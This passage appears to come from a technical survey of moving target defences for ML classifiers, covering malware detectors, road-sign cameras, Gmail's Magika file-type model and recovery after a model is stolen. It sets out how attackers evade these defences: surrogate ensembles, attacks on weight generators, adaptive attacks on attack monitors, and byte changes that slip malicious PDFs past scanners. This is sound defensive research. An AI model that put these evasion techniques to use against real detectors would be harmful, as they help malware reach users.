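They also advise designers to assume that attackers will learn the settings. One remedy they suggest is to vary which model answers each query, so that a changed answer no longer reveals a replacement. They did not test this with a pool that also regenerates. Their remaining recommendation, which they tested separately, is to watch for attacks in progress.

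### Adding an attack detector

*MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) puts a monitor in front of six existing defences, including Morphence and StratDef. The monitor keeps the last 10,000 queries from all users and scores each new one on several signs of an attack. One sign is an unusual number of features, since an attacker may add many harmless ones at once. Another is an unusually large overlap with an earlier query, because the features that make malware work have to stay in every version.

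The most influential sign comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds ordinary programs well but unusual combinations of features badly. A small model combines the scores. If it detects an attack, the system answers "malware" without running the detector, which looks to the attacker like another failed attempt.

Without the MalProtect monitor, the black-box query attack evaded the six defences more than 70 per cent of the time on average, and only veto voting limited it to any extent. Morphence's query budget evidently made little difference here either. With MalProtect, the attack evaded no defence more than about 18 per cent of the time. The monitor typically recognised the attack after two to seven queries, depending on the dataset.

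Evasion fell similarly under the grey-box attack. At the attack's peak, average evasion dropped from 91 to 6 per cent on DREBIN, from 94 to 5 on SLEIPNIR and from 84 to 13 on AndroZoo. Three detectors from other fields, including the image-similarity method by Chen and colleagues, did much worse, with average evasion of 19 to 71 per cent. Attackers of malware detectors swap whole features, so their queries can differ more from each other than successive versions of an altered photograph do.

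These results support the advice to watch for attacks, but not the use of detected attacks to trigger replacement. MalProtect blocks the query and leaves the model in place. Since the query attack uses the detector's answers only to know when to stop, blocking those answers probably protects the detector better than a new set of models would.

Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knows exactly how MalProtect works and removes some features at each step to look more ordinary. This didn't raise the evasion rate significantly, but they tested only one such strategy, on the Android data and with MalProtect protecting a single fixed network. Feng and colleagues broke several image monitors that had looked just as strong in their designers' own tests, so an outside attack on MalProtect would be more informative. In the worst case, monitoring takes 0.4 to 0.6 seconds per query with a history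 of 10,000 queries.

### Early designs and altered lists

Ryan and colleagues object that Rashid and Such tested only the original version of each defence. The study leaves out Sardino and MTDroid. MTDroid appeared in 2024, after the first version of the study but before the journal version.

They also find it unclear how often, if ever, DeepMTD refreshed its models during the tests. The objection is fair, and Rashid and Such's own remarks about DeepMTD's nearly constant answers support it. DeepMTD's poor results come from a group of 20 networks that mostly stayed the same, so they are weak evidence about what regular retraining would achieve and no evidence about replacing models every few seconds.

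Another limitation of all the evasion rates is that the attacks changed lists of features, and nobody turned the altered lists back into programs and ran them. Rashid and Such undid changes that would clearly have broken the malware, but a list can pass that check without matching any working program. In earlier work they cite, a little over 60 per cent of examples made this way ran as expected. If the same share applied here, the average evasion rate of 90.3 per cent for the black-box query attack on AndroZoo would fall to about 54 per cent.

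Attacks on complete Android apps suggest that the low query counts are realistic. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (2023) describes an attack on detectors that examine which functions in an app call which others. The attacker rebuilds the malware after each answer from the detector and needs only dozens of queries.

*DroidBreaker* (2026) compares two attacks on 100 apps. With 40 queries, the older attack, AdvDroidZero, got past detectors 84 per cent of the time on one dataset and 31 per cent on the other, without excluding apps that no longer worked. The newer attack did better, and about 46 of 50 altered apps still behaved as before. Morphence's budget of 1,000 queries would allow 25 such 40-query searches against a single pool.

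## Road-sign cameras: from retraining in a parked car to new models for every frame

A query budget has to be far below 1,000 to interrupt an attack that needs only 40 queries, and training new classifiers takes too long for that. A research group in Singapore working on road-sign cameras first designed DeepMTD, which retrained its classifiers while the car was parked. The group's second design, Sardino, skips the training and makes a new set of classifiers for every video frame, which amounts to a query budget of about one.

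Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign can't see how passing cars classify it, so they have to prepare the attack on another model and rely on it transferring. Song, Yan and Tan (2019) point out in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* that manufacturers often install the same classifier in every car and leave it unchanged until the next software update. An attacker can therefore extract it from one car and make stickers that work on all of them. Replacing the classifier in a passing car can't interrupt the attacker's search, which is already finished, so it can only ensure that the classifier differs from the one the attacker worked on.

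### Retraining while the car is idle

DeepMTD starts from the manufacturer's classifier, the base model. When the car's computer is idle, it copies the base model, adds random noise to every weight and retrains the copy on the original training images. It stops when accuracy on a separate set of images has not improved for five passes through the data. Each new copy can replace the oldest one in service. Morphence later built its student models in a similar way.

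All the copies classify each sign, and DeepMTD treats disagreement among them as evidence of an attack. The rule comes from an experiment in which Song and colleagues built adversarial examples on one network with the C&W attack and tested them on 20 newly trained networks. In 51 per cent of cases, these networks gave at least two different answers. When they all agreed, they were right 99.5 per cent of the time. Networks that misclassified an example tended to give unpredictable answers, even when the attacker had aimed for a particular one.

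DeepMTD can run with or without human help. When its networks disagree about a sign, the driver identifies it if human help is enabled; otherwise, the system returns the majority's answer.

The road-sign tests used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a collection of more than 50,000 photographs of 43 kinds of sign. Increasing the number of networks from 3 to 20 raised the share of attacks detected from around half to more than 90 per cent across this collection, MNIST and CIFAR-10. With enough noise in the copying, the networks' majority vote was right for 98 per cent of adversarial road signs. Having a driver settle disagreements between the networks raised this to nearly 100 per cent, but the driver also had to identify 4 per cent of ordinary signs. Without the driver, accuracy on ordinary signs stayed at about 97 per cent, however many networks voted.

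The vote was weaker on photographs of American Sign Language hand signs, where it defeated 81.3 per cent of attacks by itself and all of them with human help.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of attack, because C&W's tiny changes often fail on other models anyway. A single new network of the same design resisted 93 per cent of the road-sign examples without voting. Larger changes transferred more often, and an attacker making a sticker doesn't need to keep the change invisible. The journal version, *DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021), reports a 7 to 52 per cent chance that an adversarial example fools a new model.

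The tests also do not show the effect of repeated replacement. The attacker has the base model and has never seen the car's 20 copies, so the results would be the same whether the car built them last night or on the day of delivery. Rashid and Such's malware tests don't show the effect either, because DeepMTD's outputs hardly varied in them.

The 2019 paper left out attackers who know how the defence works and design their attacks around it. Ryan and colleagues think DeepMTD's resistance needs further study, partly because the retraining includes no adversarial examples. The 2021 version added an attacker who makes their own noisy copies of the base model and looks for a change that fools them together. Song and colleagues report that DeepMTD counters this attack, but that an attacker with the exact set of networks in use succeeded 50 to 57 per cent of the time.

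### What a night's retraining costs

Song and colleagues measured how long retraining takes on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a 280-gram computer with a graphics processor, built for uses such as running neural networks in vehicles. Retraining 20 networks on 34,799 road-sign images took about 45 minutes. On the Jetson Nano, a less powerful board, retraining 20 simpler hand-sign networks took 51 minutes.

Starting from a noisy copy saves less time on road signs than the paper's "up to 4x" suggests. That figure comes from CIFAR-10, where a copy needed as few as 11 passes through the training data and a new network needed 44. On road signs, a copy needed 12 or 13 passes and a new network needed 22. At that rate, training 20 new networks would take roughly 80 minutes. New networks also resisted attacks better than noisy copies, with near-perfect defence rates. A car parked all night has time to train new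 networks, at least when they are this small. Song and colleagues prefer copies because a manufacturer's real classifier may be much larger and contain expert adjustments that training from scratch would lose.

Energy is a smaller obstacle. At the board's 30-watt setting, 45 minutes of retraining uses 22.5 watt-hours, a few per cent of what an ordinary car battery holds. The drain could matter if a petrol car retrained several kinds of model every night.

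Running all 20 networks on every sign also takes time, but is rarely necessary. DeepMTD can run three networks chosen at random and stop if they agree, adding others one at a time if they don't. Even when stopping required complete agreement, it used an average of 4.1 networks on ordinary signs and 13.4 on adversarial ones. Stopping early lowered the defence rate by about 2 percentage points.

### Turning random numbers into classifiers

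*Sardino* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2022) replaces retraining with a generator, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The generator takes 256 random numbers, converts them into three short codes and turns each code into the weights of one layer of a sign classifier. Different random numbers give a different classifier. The manufacturer trains the generator once, and the car needs no training images.

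The training has three aims. For accuracy, it penalises generated classifiers that mislabel signs. For variety, it adds the penalty

exp(−*V*),

where *V* is the average variance of the weights across a batch of generated classifiers. The penalty is 1 if they are all identical and approaches 0 as their weights move apart. This rewards different weights, which do not guarantee different mistakes.

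For resistance to attack, a second network learns to produce changes δ that fool the generated classifiers. It minimises

*F*<sub>y</sub>(*x*′) − max<sub>i≠y</sub> *F*<sub>i</sub>(*x*′) + ‖δ‖,

where *x*′ = *x* + δ is the altered sign, *F*<sub>i</sub> is the classifier's score for class *i* and *y* is the true class. The first two terms together are negative when a wrong class outscores the right one, and the last keeps the change small. The generator trains alongside this network and learns to produce classifiers that label the altered signs correctly. Song and colleagues call this adversarial learning. It differs from ordinary adversarial training in that the examples come from an opponent that keeps improving and not from a fixed method such as FGSM.

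On the same Jetson board, Sardino generates 100 classifiers in about 10 milliseconds, or 0.1 milliseconds each, while DeepMTD takes 135 seconds to retrain each network. Song and colleagues tested 100,000 generated classifiers on ordinary road signs, and all were between 94.6 and 96.9 per cent accurate. A conventionally trained network scored 96.6 per cent, and a vote among 100 generated classifiers scored half a percentage point higher.

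Sardino chooses how many classifiers to use according to the time available. If the camera delivers *x* frames a second, finding the signs in a frame takes *t* seconds and there are *k* signs, each sign gets

(1/*x* − *t*) / *k* seconds.

At 25 frames a second, each frame has 40 milliseconds. Finding the signs takes 12, which leaves 14 milliseconds per sign if there are two signs and about 3 if there are nine. A small decision tree uses how busy the graphics processor has been over the last 100 milliseconds and how much power it has drawn to predict how long each possible number of classifiers would take, then picks the largest number that fits the time available. The minimum is three, and memory limits the maximum to 100. In a test with a 40-millisecond target, frames took 40.4 milliseconds on average.

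More classifiers give better protection, so Sardino is weakest when the road is busiest. An attacker might exploit this by putting up extra signs near the altered one, though Song and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Where Sardino's defence rates come from

Song and colleagues first gave the attacker the training images but not the generator. The attacker trained a surrogate and used it to build four kinds of attack. Two, FGSM and C&W, alter each image separately. The other two each apply a single pattern to every image, one across the whole image and the other within a patch. Sardino's figures are for a setting that wrongly flagged about 2 per cent of ordinary signs.

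| Attack | Fooled the attacker's surrogate | Defence rate: adversarial training | Defence rate: Sardino |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 97.4% | 35.7% | 96.3% |
| C&W | 100% | 25% | 97.5% |
| One pattern for all images | 45% | 85% | 91.5% |
| Patch | 33.1% | 68% | 88.2% |

For the two attacks that reuse a pattern, the gains are smaller than they look. The patch failed on 67 per cent of images even against the surrogate. If the defence rate counts every altered sign, adversarial training barely raised it against the patch, while Sardino raised it from 67 to 88 per cent.

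The adversarially trained network's 25 per cent against C&W is suspiciously low, given that an ordinary new network in the DeepMTD tests resisted 93 per cent of C&W examples from the same collection of signs. The attacker may have worked directly on the adversarially trained network, or used a stronger version of the attack. Most of Sardino's 97.5 per cent may likewise come from using a different network from the attacker's. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough.

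When the classifiers disagree too much, Sardino refers the sign to a person. This raises every rate in Sardino's column, because Song and colleagues assume that the person is always right. No driver can answer within 40 milliseconds, the time between frames at 25 frames a second. At that frame rate, flagging 2 per cent of ordinary signs would also produce a false alarm every two seconds while a sign is in view, so a usable system would have to combine several frames before asking the driver. Referral can also help with mailboxes and banners that the camera has mistaken for signs, because the classifiers tend to disagree about those too.

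Adversarial learning also helped, as generators trained with it did better than both those trained without it and DeepMTD's retrained networks. Song and colleagues ran these comparisons on digital images and did not put altered signs in front of the camera in their road tests.

Replacing the classifiers made a difference against attackers who knew more about the system. An attacker who had the exact set of classifiers in use fooled the system 52 per cent of the time when it flagged 1.1 per cent of ordinary signs, and 37 per cent of the time when it flagged 5.2 per cent. Song and colleagues then tested an attacker who had only the generator, and so could produce similar sets but not the one in the car. The defence succeeded much more often against this attacker, although the paper shows the result only as a curve and gives no numbers.

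That difference measures the value of keeping the current classifiers secret. Replacing them provides this benefit only if an attacker would otherwise have stolen them in time to use them. Neither paper measures how long such a theft takes. Someone who has to extract the weights, compute a change, print it and stick it on a sign probably needs hours. If so, replacing the classifiers every night would protect the car almost as well as replacing them every 40 milliseconds. Someone who projects an image onto the sign could act faster, but would need constant access to the car's memory. Song and colleagues exclude attackers who have broken into the system, because such attackers could sabotage it directly.

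### Untested classifiers and small networks

Sardino has no time to check the accuracy of classifiers it uses for a single frame. Testing a set of 100 on 4,410 signs took 7.2 seconds, or 180 frames at 25 frames a second. Ryan and colleagues describe skipping the check as a compromise that other systems might not need to make. The narrow range of accuracy among 100,000 classifiers suggests that a badly broken one is rare, and a vote among 100 would hide its errors, though a vote among three might not. Checking each set and changing it every 7.2 seconds would still be far faster than an attacker with a printer could respond, but the checks would use processor time that the camera needs.

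The networks are also very small. DeepMTD's road-sign classifier has four convolutional layers, which detect patterns in an image, and Sardino's has two. Ryan and colleagues say the two systems use the same networks, but the Sardino paper specifies the smaller one. Both networks classify signs that another program has already found and cropped.

Finding the sign takes a much larger network, and generators grow quickly with the network they have to produce. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, calculated that a generator for a small version of YOLO, a widely used object detector, would need 635 million parameters, 88 times as many as the detector itself. They made the generator produce corrections to a fixed detector instead of complete weights. For a layer with weight matrix Θ, the new weights are

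Θ′ = Θ + *BA*,

where *B* has only four columns and *A* only four rows. For a layer of 256 × 256 weights, the generator then produces 2,048 numbers instead of 65,536. This cut the generator to about 10 million parameters.

Wu and colleagues tested patches that hide a stop sign from the detector. Ten generated detectors examined each picture, and the system kept every object that at least one of them found. Some versions also used the random numbers to shuffle the pixels within small blocks of the image. The shuffle was different for each detector, and each had learned to process images shuffled in its own way. The accuracy score runs from 0 to 1.

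| Version | Attack success | Accuracy score on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 72.8% | 0.562 |
| Generated weights, no aim of variety | 70.5% | 0.562 |
| Generated weights, trained for variety | 61.3% | 0.544 |
| Pixel shuffling, no aim of variety | 49.8% | 0.476 |
| Shuffling and training for variety | 19.5% | 0.424 |

New weights alone therefore gave little protection, even with ten detectors and a rule that favoured finding the sign. Making the weights more different stopped helping beyond a certain point, while accuracy fell sharply. A generator with hundreds of random inputs can produce a practically unlimited number of detectors, but they may still share most of their weaknesses.

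Combining the ten detectors' outputs with the original detector's brought the accuracy score back to 0.541 with little loss of protection. In an outdoor test with a printed patch, this version missed the sign in 2.5 per cent of frames on average. It did less well in a trial on another organisation's vehicle, where attack success fell from 75.9 to 31.0 per cent.

Weights that protect a model using one kind of sensor may not protect a model using another. In *Dynamic Defense for Car-Borne LiDAR Vehicle Detection*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a generator to protect detectors that find vehicles by laser, and report that it withstood adaptive attacks better than adversarial training did. Wu and colleagues explain that attacks on laser sensors usually add a few false points and leave the vehicle's shape intact, while a patch spoils the features a camera-based model relies on.

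On the Jetson board, the full system takes about 13 times as long per frame as the original detector, but generating the weights for new detectors takes only an eighth of that time. Most of the rest is spent running ten detectors, which a fixed set would also require. The board processes 5.4 frames a second, so a car at 40 kilometres an hour travels about two metres between frames.

A second version runs the generated detectors only after a tracked sign has vanished abruptly for three frames. Until then it runs at the original detector's speed, and under attack it averages 13.9 frames a second. The generated detectors may never run if the patch hides the sign from the moment it comes into view.

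### Attacking everything the generator can produce

When every input gets new classifiers, the generator is what stays the same, and an attacker can aim at that. Let *f*<sub>z</sub> be the classifier that the generator makes from random numbers *z*. Instead of fooling one classifier, the attacker looks for the change δ with the highest

P<sub>z</sub>( *f*<sub>z</sub>(*x* + δ) ≠ *y* ),

the share of all possible classifiers that it fools. Drawing new random numbers leaves this share as it was. A patch that fools 40 per cent of them has a 40 per cent chance against any single new one, however often the car renews its classifiers. An attacker who has the generator can also measure the share in private, on thousands of sample classifiers. The same holds for whole sets of classifiers and the way they vote.

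Wu and colleagues ran attacks of this kind on AdROD. A patch built on the original detector alone succeeded 19.5 per cent of the time. An attacker who had the generator and averaged over two generated detectors at a time reached 25.7 per cent. An attacker who instead had a stock of previously generated weights reached 24.1 per cent, so weights keep most of their usefulness to an attacker after they go out of service.

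Averaging over ten detectors at a time reduced the attack's success rate to 15.3 per cent. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that one patch can hardly fool so many detectors. But the same patches hid the sign from the original detector only 22.2 per cent of the time, down from 72.8, even though the attacker was optimising against that detector too. The attacker's search may have been too short or badly tuned for the harder problem. The figure of 25.7 per cent is therefore best read as a minimum for what a determined attacker could achieve.

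The operator can respond by replacing the generator, but that requires more training. AdROD's generator took about 10 hours to train on a workstation graphics card. In these tests, a new generator would help little, because most of the attacker's success came from the original detector, which every generator would build on.

### The same odds on a road and at an upload filter

Ryan and colleagues call renewing the model for every task "the logical endgame" of moving target defence. Whether it helps depends on how many times the attacker has to succeed.

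A patch on a stop sign has to work in frame after frame. In Wu and colleagues' driving simulation, the car starts to brake once it has detected the sign in three frames within a short time, at least two of them consecutive. If a patch hid the sign with an independent probability of 25.7 per cent in each frame, the chance of the car detecting it in fewer than three frames out of ten would be about 1 in 2,000. With a fixed set of detectors, a patch that works in one frame is likely to work in the next, so the attacker needs to succeed only once. Renewing the detectors should break up some long runs of failures, although the frames are still not independent, because the patch and most of the detectors' weaknesses stay the same. In the simulation, the version of AdROD that renews its detectors for every frame missed no stop signs at speeds up to 40 kilometres an hour.

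Someone trying to get a file past an upload filter needs to succeed only once. If a new classifier checks the file on each attempt, and each has a 25.7 per cent chance of accepting it, the file has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. A fixed classifier that rejected the file on the first attempt would reject it on all ten.

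## Gmail's file-type classifier and leaked models: replacing a model the attacker already holds

Gmail scans attachments for malware, and an attacker needs to get only one infected file through. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, describes an attack on Magika, a classifier that Gmail used to recognise file types. Google had published Magika as open-source software, and for a time the published copy had the same parameters as the one in Gmail. An attacker could therefore prepare the altered file offline, without querying Gmail. A query budget gives no protection against this, and replacing the model helps only if attacks built on the published copy fail on the new one.

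### Fooling the model in front of the scanner

Thorough malware scanners are slow, and many handle only one kind of file, so Gmail scans files in stages. A quick check looks for known malware. File-type classifiers, including Magika, then identify the file's type, and Gmail passes it to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file can go to a scanner that wasn't designed for PDFs. An attacker then only has to fool Magika, a simpler model, instead of the PDF scanner, which is difficult to fool.

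Magika allowed Google to send 11 per cent more files to specialised document scanners, but its developers had never presented it as resistant to attack. The version in the study reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, however large the file is, taking 512 each from the beginning, middle and end.

Nasr and colleagues tested 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. Knowing the model's exact parameters, they could make it misclassify 90 per cent of the files by changing five bytes in each. Some of these changes could have damaged the files, so they repeated the attack on seven common formats and changed only bytes that don't affect how a file works, such as comments. They then had to change 13 bytes per file to reach the same success rate.

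With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF to their own account, and Gmail delivered it. Changing 13 bytes is enough to fool Magika, but the file also had to get past other checks. An attacker could change more bytes, since most common binary formats have room for over 1,000 such changes and nobody reads a file's raw bytes. Byte counts are mainly useful for comparing defences.

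### What a replacement has to achieve

A replacement for a published model doesn't have to withstand every attack. It has to leave the attacker no better off than if the old model had stayed secret. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, put this as a difference between two probabilities:

P(success with the published model) − P(success without it).

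One study looked at companies that keep a large model on a server and put a small version of it on customers' phones. In tests on 19 pairs of image classifiers, adversarial examples built on the small model fooled the large one up to 100 per cent of the time. Attackers who combined the small model with queries to the server needed 10 to 100 times fewer queries.

Hong and colleagues point out that the company could reduce the difference to zero by training the two models on different data, with different architectures and different settings. An attacker could train an unrelated model without the company's help, so having one from the company would be no advantage. But the company would have to collect two datasets and maintain two training systems, and the small model would probably be less accurate. Most of the cheaper options change only the data, only the architecture or only the settings.

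### A new random seed

The easiest way to replace a model is to train it again. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed. A new seed produces a model with completely different parameters but about the same accuracy.

Nasr and colleagues built adversarial examples on one version of Magika and tried them on another that differed only in this way. When they changed ten bytes, 35 per cent of the examples succeeded. An operator who saw only that figure might conclude that retraining had stopped most attacks.

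However, an attacker who can train one surrogate can train several and look for changes that fool all of them. Such changes tend to exploit weaknesses that the target shares. In Nasr and colleagues' plots, the success rate rises with the number of surrogates until it approaches that of an attack on the exact model. Even one extra surrogate helped considerably. With more surrogates, the attacker also needed to change fewer bytes to reach a success rate of 50 or 90 per cent.

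The attacker needs data for this, but it doesn't have to be Google's. Nasr and colleagues trained the surrogates on their own collection of 20 million files, gathered from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and GitHub, a code-sharing site.

Image classifiers have the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested attacks on seven image classifiers chosen because their architectures differed from those of the surrogate models. The success rate rose steadily with the number of surrogates, but with only a few, it depended heavily on which ones the attacker had. More surrogates also help an attacker who can send a few queries. Cai and colleagues reached a 98 per cent success rate against one classifier with ten surrogates.

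Frequent retraining is less useful if old generations of the classifier leak or the operator publishes them, because each one gives the attacker another surrogate that they don't have to train. Changing the parameters without changing the function they compute helps even less. Brown and colleagues showed that an attacker can undo such a change, at least for a single layer, by converting the weights to a standard form.

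### Changing the architecture, the input or the training

Nasr and colleagues next gave the private model a different architecture from the published one. An attacker with only the published model then succeeded less often than when the two shared an architecture. The attacker's success rate rose again after it trained surrogates of many designs, with one to four convolutional layers and various layer sizes. The attacker could therefore improve its attack without knowing the private design, by covering enough of the likely ones.

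The operator can also hide which bytes the model reads. The private model still reads 1,536 bytes in three passages, but the passages vary in length, and each starts up to a few hundred bytes earlier or later than in the published Magika. Changing a byte that the private model never reads has no effect, so attacks built on a single surrogate did much worse. But with up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading from different random positions, the attacker's success rate rose above 90 per cent.

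An attacker who could send test files to the private model needed fewer surrogates, because the model's outputs helped narrow down the hidden positions. These positions have the same weakness as the memory addresses in *Hacking Blind*, which an attacker could guess one byte at a time. Choosing new positions regularly would make earlier test results useless, but it would not affect an attacker who had trained surrogates for the whole range.

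Nasr and colleagues used adversarial training to build private models, training them on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes changed to fool the published model. Each private model resisted attacks that changed about as many bytes as its training examples, but nearly all attacks that changed more bytes succeeded. Accuracy on ordinary files also fell, from 99 per cent to 97 per cent with ten-byte examples and to below 90 per cent with fifteen-byte ones.

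They also tried a method that Hong and colleagues had proposed for phone models, called similarity unpairing. A model's gradient shows which changes to an input would alter its score fastest, and attacks transfer well between models whose gradients point the same way. The operator can penalise this during training by minimising

*L* + λ*C*,

where *L* is the model's error on ordinary inputs, *C* measures how similar the two models' gradients are and λ sets the balance between the two aims. In Hong and colleagues' image tests, attacks transferred 50 to 80 per cent less often after this training, and attackers needed 2 to 10 times as many queries.

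On Magika, the method helped against an attacker who had only the published model, but it lost much of its effect when the attacker trained more surrogates with the same penalty. In both studies, the operator retrained the model that outsiders would receive. After a leak, the operator can't change the model the attacker already holds, so it would have to apply the penalty to the replacement instead.

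### Scrambling the input with a secret key

The defence Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes before they reach the model. It is based on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used encryption method that works on blocks of 16 bytes. Magika's input fills 96 of these blocks. In each round, AES swaps every byte for another according to a fixed table, rearranges and mixes the bytes within the block, and combines them with a secret key. The operator trains the private model on bytes scrambled with one key, then scrambles every incoming file with the same key.

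Full encryption would hide the patterns that the model needs to recognise a file. In a standard round of AES, changing one input byte alters four of the 16 bytes in the block, and after two rounds it alters all of them. Two almost identical file headers would then have nothing visible in common. Nasr and colleagues found that accuracy fell considerably with more rounds, so they used one round, which takes less than a microsecond per file.

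They also scrambled each block separately, so identical blocks still look identical afterwards. This is a serious flaw in ordinary encryption because it reveals patterns in the data, but here the model depends on those patterns. A version that made each block depend on the one before lost too much accuracy.

To test the defence, Nasr and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew everything about it except the key and the private model's parameters. The attacker trained 512 surrogates, each with its own key and seed, and looked for changes that fooled all of them. When the attacker changed 50 bytes, only 20 per cent of attacks succeeded. Some of these successes may not have depended on the surrogates, because changing many bytes at random also causes mistakes.

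Each surrogate in the experiment resembles a retired generation of the classifier with its own key, so an attacker who had stolen 512 old generations might do little better against the next one. Real generations would all be trained on Google's own data, which could help the attacker somewhat. The operator would also have to retrain the model for each new key, because the key changes how the bytes are scrambled.

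An attacker who obtains the current key and model can fool the model directly. The key also doesn't prevent query attacks, and Nasr and colleagues expect that such an attack would succeed with enough queries. Replacing the key and model together might interrupt the attack, but they did not test this.

### Why a seed is a weaker secret than a key

The attacker doesn't need to guess the private model's seed, which can have billions of possible values. Models trained with different seeds take the same bytes of the same kinds of file as input and learn many of the same patterns, so the attacker can find out most of what they need to know about the private model from surrogates trained with other seeds. An attacker who holds a generator like Sardino's has the same advantage.

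The same altered byte becomes a different input to the model under each key, so a change designed to mislead one model usually has no particular effect on another. Searching across 512 surrogates therefore finds few shared weaknesses.

Hidden reading positions fall between a seed and a key. If each of the three passages could start up to 300 bytes earlier or later, there would be 601³, or about 217 million, combinations. But 4,096 surrogates were enough, probably because models with nearby reading positions share many of the same input bytes. For an operator choosing a secret, the number of possible values matters less than how much the resulting models differ.

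Nasr and colleagues suspect that scrambling works well for Magika because file types have very different patterns, some of which remain recognisable after scrambling. They warn that it could make other classifiers less accurate on harder tasks, where the patterns are subtler.

### Recovering from a stolen image classifier

In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) looked for a way to replace an image classifier after someone steals it from a server. They assume that the operator notices the theft but cannot collect new training data. The limit on new data is realistic, because one of their tests uses pictures of skin lesions that took 20 years to gather.

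The Neo system makes each version of a model different by adding unrelated images to its training data. An image generator produces a separate set for each class, and the operator labels the images as that class. One version might learn to label stop signs as cats, and the next might label them as ships. Training on these images shifts the model's decision boundaries, but accuracy on the real task falls by less than one percentage point because users are unlikely to send such images.

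Replacing the model gives little protection when it is the only defence. Attacks built on the stolen versions still fooled the next version 86.6 per cent of the time on average.

Neo therefore uses the stolen versions to recognise attacks. An attacker typically alters an image until the stolen model is almost certain of the wrong class. The new version may make the same mistake, but usually with less confidence. For an input *x* that the new version assigns to class *y*, Neo calculates

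Δ(*x*) = max<sub>j</sub> [ ℓ(*F*<sub>new</sub>(*x*), *y*) − ℓ(*F*<sub>j</sub>(*x*), *y*) ],

where *F*<sub>j</sub> is the *j*th stolen version and ℓ is the negative logarithm of a model's confidence in *y*. If a stolen version is 99.9 per cent confident and the new one 40 per cent, Δ is about 0.92. For an ordinary photograph that they classify with 95 and 93 per cent confidence, it is about 0.02. Neo flags an input as an attack when Δ exceeds a threshold.

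After one theft, Neo caught at least 99.3 per cent of attacks with its threshold set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of ordinary images, and at least 98.9 per cent with it set to wrongly flag 1 per cent.

### How many thefts Neo withstood

An attacker who has stolen several versions can build examples that fool all of them and are less closely fitted to any one version. For one common attack on CIFAR-10, typical values of Δ fell from 1.62 after one theft to 0.60 after seven, and the share of attacks that Neo detected fell to 81 per cent.

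Shan and colleagues count the service as recovered if at most 20 per cent of attacks succeed. By this standard, Neo withstood between 7.1 and 10.9 thefts on average, depending on the images and the attack. Earlier methods for training models with different weaknesses withstood fewer than two. A 20 per cent success rate would be too high for an upload filter, because an attacker needs to get only one file through.

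The next tests used seven adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knew how Neo worked and had its image generator and a tenth of the original training data.

In some attacks, the attacker tried to avoid making the stolen model too confident by varying the image at random during the search, aiming for a lower confidence, or moving the finished example away from the best point just far enough to satisfy the filter. None of these methods lowered the number of thefts that Neo withstood by more than about one. When the attacker moved the finished example, fewer than 36 per cent of the examples fooled the new version, and 37 per cent of those got past the filter, so at most about 13 per cent succeeded overall.

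In other attacks, the attacker tried to turn the stolen models into new versions. The methods included deleting some weights and retraining, training surrogates on the stolen model's outputs, and making the model unlearn its hidden images before training it on others. The last method was the most effective, reducing the number of thefts the defence withstood on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 to 5.4. Changing a stolen model more made the attack harder to recognise, but the adversarial examples then transferred less often to the version in service.

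The limit on the attacker's training data favours Neo. An attacker with as much data as the one in the Magika study could train many models from scratch using Neo's method. Neo's filter detects adversarial examples by their fit to a stolen version, and examples built on the attacker's own models would not have that fit. Shan and colleagues assume that proprietary data make training such models difficult, which may be true for skin-lesion classifiers but not for classifiers whose training data anyone can collect.

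Neo also has to run every stolen version on every input. After seven thefts, classifying a CIFAR-10 image took 35 milliseconds instead of 5. All those versions are on the server, so an attacker who breaks in once at that point gets them all.

### Choosing a replacement that differs

Some of the same researchers later tested Neo's approach again and got worse results. In *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024) found that after seven thefts on CIFAR-10, 56 per cent of attacks got past both the filter and the new version. Without the filter, 99.9 per cent succeeded. The 2024 study trained each model for 20 passes through the data, compared with 100 in the earlier study, which may partly explain the worse results. Neo's figure of about seven thefts evidently depends on how the operator trains the models and how the attacker builds the examples.

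Ding and colleagues traced the weakness to Neo's random choice of hidden images. They showed this first with a simple classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. Let *A*<sub>1</sub> be the region where the first version wrongly accepts inputs, and *A*<sub>2</sub> the same region for the second. The share of possible attacks on the first that also work on the second is

area(*A*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>2</sub>) / area(*A*<sub>1</sub>).

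If the two lines slope in opposite directions and cross at a suitable point, the regions don't overlap and no attacks transfer. A single hidden training point can determine the slope. If each version's point is chosen at random, the two points fall on the same side half the time, and many attacks then transfer. Changing the random seed has no effect on this kind of classifier, because training always finds the same line.

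Room for different lines is limited, however. In one worked example, Ding and colleagues could keep the overlap with all earlier versions at zero for a series of two, but their upper limit on the overlap rose to about 0.4 for a series of eight.

For real image classifiers, the researchers trained 50 candidates with different hidden images. After each theft, they built attacks on all the stolen versions and deployed the candidate that best resisted those attacks. The table shows how often attacks fooled the next version on CIFAR-10.

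| Versions stolen so far | Attack success without Neo's filter | With Neo's filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% |
| 7 | 75% | 22% |

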